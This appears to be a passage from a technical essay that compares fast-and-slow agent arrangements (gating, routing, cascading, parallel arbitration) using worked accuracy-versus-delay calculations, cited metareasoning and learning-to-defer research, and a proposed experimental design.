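The parallel pair with the 95 per cent arbiter is 5.025 percentage points more accurate than the gated agent but 6.45 seconds slower, so it is the better choice when c is below 0.05025/6.45, or about 0.0078. The gated agent is better than the fast process alone when c is below 0.119/3.5, or 0.034.

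The gated agent is the best of the five if a mistake is as bad as 29 to 128 seconds of waiting. If mistakes matter more than that, the parallel pair with the good arbiter is better, and if they matter less, the agent shouldn't deliberate. Without a good arbiter, the alternative to the gated agent is the slow process alone, which is better only if a mistake is worse than about 248 seconds of waiting.

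These figures count delay but not computation. The parallel pair also runs the slow process almost three times as often.

### Better gates and shared errors

Keeping the deferral rate at 35 per cent isolates the effect of which cases the gate defers. A gate that deferred at random would be 75.1 per cent accurate. One that caught 83 per cent of the fast process's errors would be as accurate as the slow process alone, with about a third of the delay. One that caught them all would be 87.8 per cent accurate, better than the parallel pair with the 95 per cent arbiter. The original gate's AUROC of 0.75 is between the 0.68 in ReDAct's household games and the 0.89 of the best model in the Doom tests.

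The formula probably overestimates the accuracy of an agent with a gate, because it assumes that the slow process is equally likely to correct an error whether or not the gate would catch it. A gate that detects hard questions will tend to catch errors that are also hard for the slow process to correct. If the slow process corrected only half of the caught errors, accuracy would fall from 81.9 to 79.8 per cent.

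How often the two processes are wrong together affects the parallel pair more. The next table varies only this and keeps their separate accuracies at 70 and 84.5 per cent.

| | Independent errors | Original example | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4.7% | 12.0% | 15.5% |
| Default-interventionist | 85.6% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| Parallel, r = 80% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 81.6% |
| Parallel, r = 95% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 83.8% |
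| r needed to beat the slow process alone | 70.0% | 83.7% | Impossible |

Even the mediocre arbiter is useful if the two processes make independent errors. With maximum overlap, the fast process is never right when the slow one is wrong, so an arbiter can only lower accuracy. A single network used in both modes is probably closer to maximum overlap, shown in the right-hand column.

All of these formulas require h, which a designer can estimate by auditing a small sample of the answers that the gate accepts, much as *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes. In the example, the gate accepts 650 fast answers, of which 90 are wrong. Auditing 5 per cent of them means checking about 33 answers and finding four or five mistakes, so the estimated error rate has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points at the same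 audit rate takes nearly 10,000 decisions.

### Deciding whether one answer is worth checking

For a single decision, let p be the probability that the fast answer is wrong. Calling the slow process is worthwhile if

0.6p − 0.05(1 − p) > 10c

The left side is the chance of correcting a mistake minus the chance of making a right answer wrong. At c = 0.01, the agent should defer when p exceeds 0.23, meaning its calibrated confidence is below 0.77. Even with no penalty for time, it should keep answers with a confidence above about 0.92, because the slow process would make more of them wrong than it corrected.

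This is a simple case of the value of computation, a concept from research on how agents should control their own reasoning. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision with its own expected value. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises their later definition of a computation's value as the expected benefit of replacing the current default action, minus the loss from the time spent computing. The gate that Keramati and colleagues proposed for animals makes the same comparison.

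The theory needs a default action, so it naturally fits default-interventionist control. But the default can also come from the search itself. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, describes an Othello program that keeps taking the search step with the highest net value until no step is worth the computation, then plays the best move found. It won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep, and examined about 76,000 positions compared with 4.6 million for its opponent. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

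A gate has to estimate the value of the whole call to the slow process, not just its first step. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that a rule that looks only one computation ahead never continues when the best rule would stop, but often stops too early, because changing a decision can take several computations. For example, a gate that evaluated only the first second of a 10-second chain of reasoning might estimate no benefit and never start it.

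They also proved that the best rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the example, perfect information would raise accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent, so at c = 0.01 no slow process, however good, is worth running for more than 30 seconds per decision on average.

### Learning when to defer

The figures 0.6 and 0.05 are averages, and the slow process won't be equally good at every question. Suppose the fast process has a confidence of 0.6 on two questions, and the slow process has a 90 per cent chance of getting the first right but only a 50 per cent chance of getting the second right. A confidence gate treats both questions the same way, although only the first is worth deferring to the slow process.

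Research on **learning to defer** addresses this problem, often with a human expert as the slow process. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the field to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016 and by Madras and colleagues in 2018. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes the ideal rule as picking whichever option has the lower expected loss on each input. If all mistakes are equally bad and deferring adds no loss, the model should defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

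Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the deferral rule together by giving the model an extra output that means "defer". The model can then specialize in cases where the expert is weak. This should improve the pair's accuracy, but the model may answer poorly on questions it usually defers. That would be a problem for an agent that sometimes has to act before the expert replies.

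### Choosing before the fast process answers

Pre-emptive choice skips the fast pass on every decision that goes to the slow process. At a deferral rate of 35 per cent, this cuts the mean delay by 0.0175 seconds. At c = 0.01, it would lose this advantage if it caught just 0.1 percentage points fewer of the fast process's errors. If it caught 60 per cent of them instead of 70, accuracy would fall to 80.0 per cent.

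The choice is closer when the fast process is slower. If it took 5 seconds, skipping it would save 1.75 seconds on average, and the rule could catch about 9 percentage points fewer errors and still match the gate overall. An agent with spare hardware can avoid the trade-off by starting both processes together and cancelling the slow one when the gate accepts the fast answer. This gives it the gate's accuracy and the pre-emptive agent's delay, but wastes a little computation.

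The fast answer adds more evidence on some tasks than on others. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) compares routing, which is pre-emptive choice, with cascading, in which one model answers before the system decides whether to call the next. Both used the same models and range of budgets. The scores below are areas under the quality-cost curve, in per cent. The baseline mixes models in fixed proportions regardless of the question.

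| Task and models | Baseline | Routing | Cascading | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, ten models | 40.5 | 40.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Mathematics and coding, Qwen | 45.2 | 58.2 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| Classification, Gemma | 61.7 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.8 |

In software repair, the cascade could check each answer perfectly by running the tests that a correct fix has to pass, while the question alone gave the router almost no useful information. In the second row, some models specialised in mathematics and others in code, and the router's input included the benchmark each question came from. On classification, neither kind of estimate was good, and all the gains were small.

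The combined method can start with any model and still call another after a poor answer. It matched or beat both other methods in all three rows. Routing may work poorly with reasoning models because, according to *MetaCtrl* (2026), the question alone gives only limited evidence of how much computation a particular model will need.

### Deadlines and changing situations

A deadline affects the arrangements differently from a steady penalty per second. If the agent has 5 seconds, only the fast answer is available. If it has 12 seconds and gains nothing by finishing early, it may as well run the slow process every time, and a gate saves only computation.

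Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proved which sequence of procedures is best under several kinds of time pressure. Their example is a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. With a known deadline, the machine should run only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain but a signal marks its arrival, it can be better to run a quick procedure and then a slower one, so an answer is always ready.

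Suppose the deadline in the example is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 20 seconds, and a missing answer counts as wrong:

| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Slow process alone | 42.3% |
| Fast process alone | 69.8% |
| Default-interventionist | 75.7% |
| Fast process, then always the slow one | 77.0% |
| Both started together, slow answer preferred | 77.1% |

Having a fast answer ready matters a great deal here. Starting the slow process 0.05 seconds earlier hardly matters at all.

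By Russell and Subramanian's theorem, a single procedure is best when there is a fixed penalty per second. There is still a range in which the gated agent does better, because it can stop when a particular fast answer looks good, while the programs in the theorem run a fixed sequence regardless of the answer.

A slow answer can also go out of date, as often happens in games that continue while a model reasons. Suppose the situation changes during one in five slow calls and makes the slow answer wrong. The accuracy of the slow process alone then falls to 67.6 per cent, below that of the fast process, while the gated agent still reaches 76.7 per cent.

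### Actions that cannot be undone

If the agent can easily reverse an action, it can act on the fast answer at once, run the slow process every time, and change course if the answers differ. The final accuracy is 84.5 per cent, with almost no wait, but 30 per cent of first actions are wrong and stand for 10 seconds. If each of these counts as a twentieth of a full error, the score at c = 0.01 is about 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the gated agent and 0.77 for the parallel pair with the good arbiter. This score doesn't include a penalty for switching.

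When an action is irreversible, the first answer is final, so acting at once gives 70 per cent accuracy whatever the slow process finds later. Mistakes are often worse too. If an irreversible mistake is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, a second of delay is only 0.001 times as bad as an irreversible mistake. The parallel pair then scores 0.86 and the gated agent 0.82, which reverses the ranking.

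A single agent may therefore need more than one arrangement. For example, it could use a gate for ordinary actions and follow *SPECMEM*'s rule of always waiting for the slow process before irreversible ones.

### A fair experiment

A decisive experiment would use the same two models and the same inputs and change only the arrangement. It needs at least five versions of the agent: the fast process alone, the slow process alone, pre-emptive choice, a gate, and a parallel pair with an arbiter. Comparing the gate with one that defers at random would show how much of any gain comes from choosing which decisions to defer. The researchers should set every threshold, and train the arbiter, on decisions that are not used in the test.

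On tasks where the situation doesn't change while the agent decides, the researchers can record both models' answers once and apply every arrangement to the same records. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 2.6-point gap between the gated agent and the slow process alone, they would need about 950 replayed decisions, compared with about 3,200 for each version if every version answered different questions.

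*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a comparison of fast decision models, gave every system the same frozen inputs. Because the accuracy tests ran in batches, it measured delay separately, running 163 items one at a time. It also found that Jev, which its developer hosts, gave the same decision on only 96.3 per cent of 2,783 inputs when retested five days later. A change in 3.7 per cent of decisions could hide most of the differences calculated above, so the researchers need models whose versions they can fix.

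**Matched computation.** The gated agent calls the slow process on 35 per cent of decisions, so with the same total computation as the parallel pair, it could reason for nearly 29 seconds per call. It would match the 10-second slow process if the extra time raised its correction rate from 60 to 72 per cent. The experiment should therefore report results both with equal time per call and with equal total computation. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of controlling the same worker models with the same limit on model calls, and cautions that equal calls do not mean equal tokens, delay or computation.

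**Difficulty and time pressure.** These should vary independently, and this part has to run live, because each action changes the situations that follow.

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) compares arrangements that use nearly the same amount of computation. Its agent plays real-time Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake with a fixed AlphaZero-style planner. A small trained gate sets each search to last one to four game frames. While the search runs, the planner's policy network chooses each move in about 2 milliseconds. The search gets 32 simulations per frame whatever its length, so only the timing of the computation changes. The gate beat every fixed search length in all three games, and also in speed versions of Hex and Go, where thinking uses up the player's clock.

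This is good evidence for adapting the length of deliberation to the situation, but it doesn't compare the two psychological arrangements. The search runs no matter which option the gate picks, and the agent always takes the search's move, so it has no arbiter and never simply keeps the fast answer.

Other studies each leave out at least one arrangement. Labiosa and Hanna varied the cost of planning, the skill of the fast policy and the randomness of the environment, but they did not test a parallel version. Bailo did not test one either, and Wen and colleagues did not test a gated version.

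The easiest way to fill the gap may be to add the missing versions to Wen and colleagues' games. Testing each version in three games, at three difficulty levels and four speeds, with 32 runs of each combination, would take 1,152 runs. The calculation predicts that a gate will do best where the fast model's confidence is informative and the slow model rarely changes the move. Because it treats every decision as separate, it makes no prediction about plans that take several steps to prepare, where a planner that is already running should have its largest advantage.
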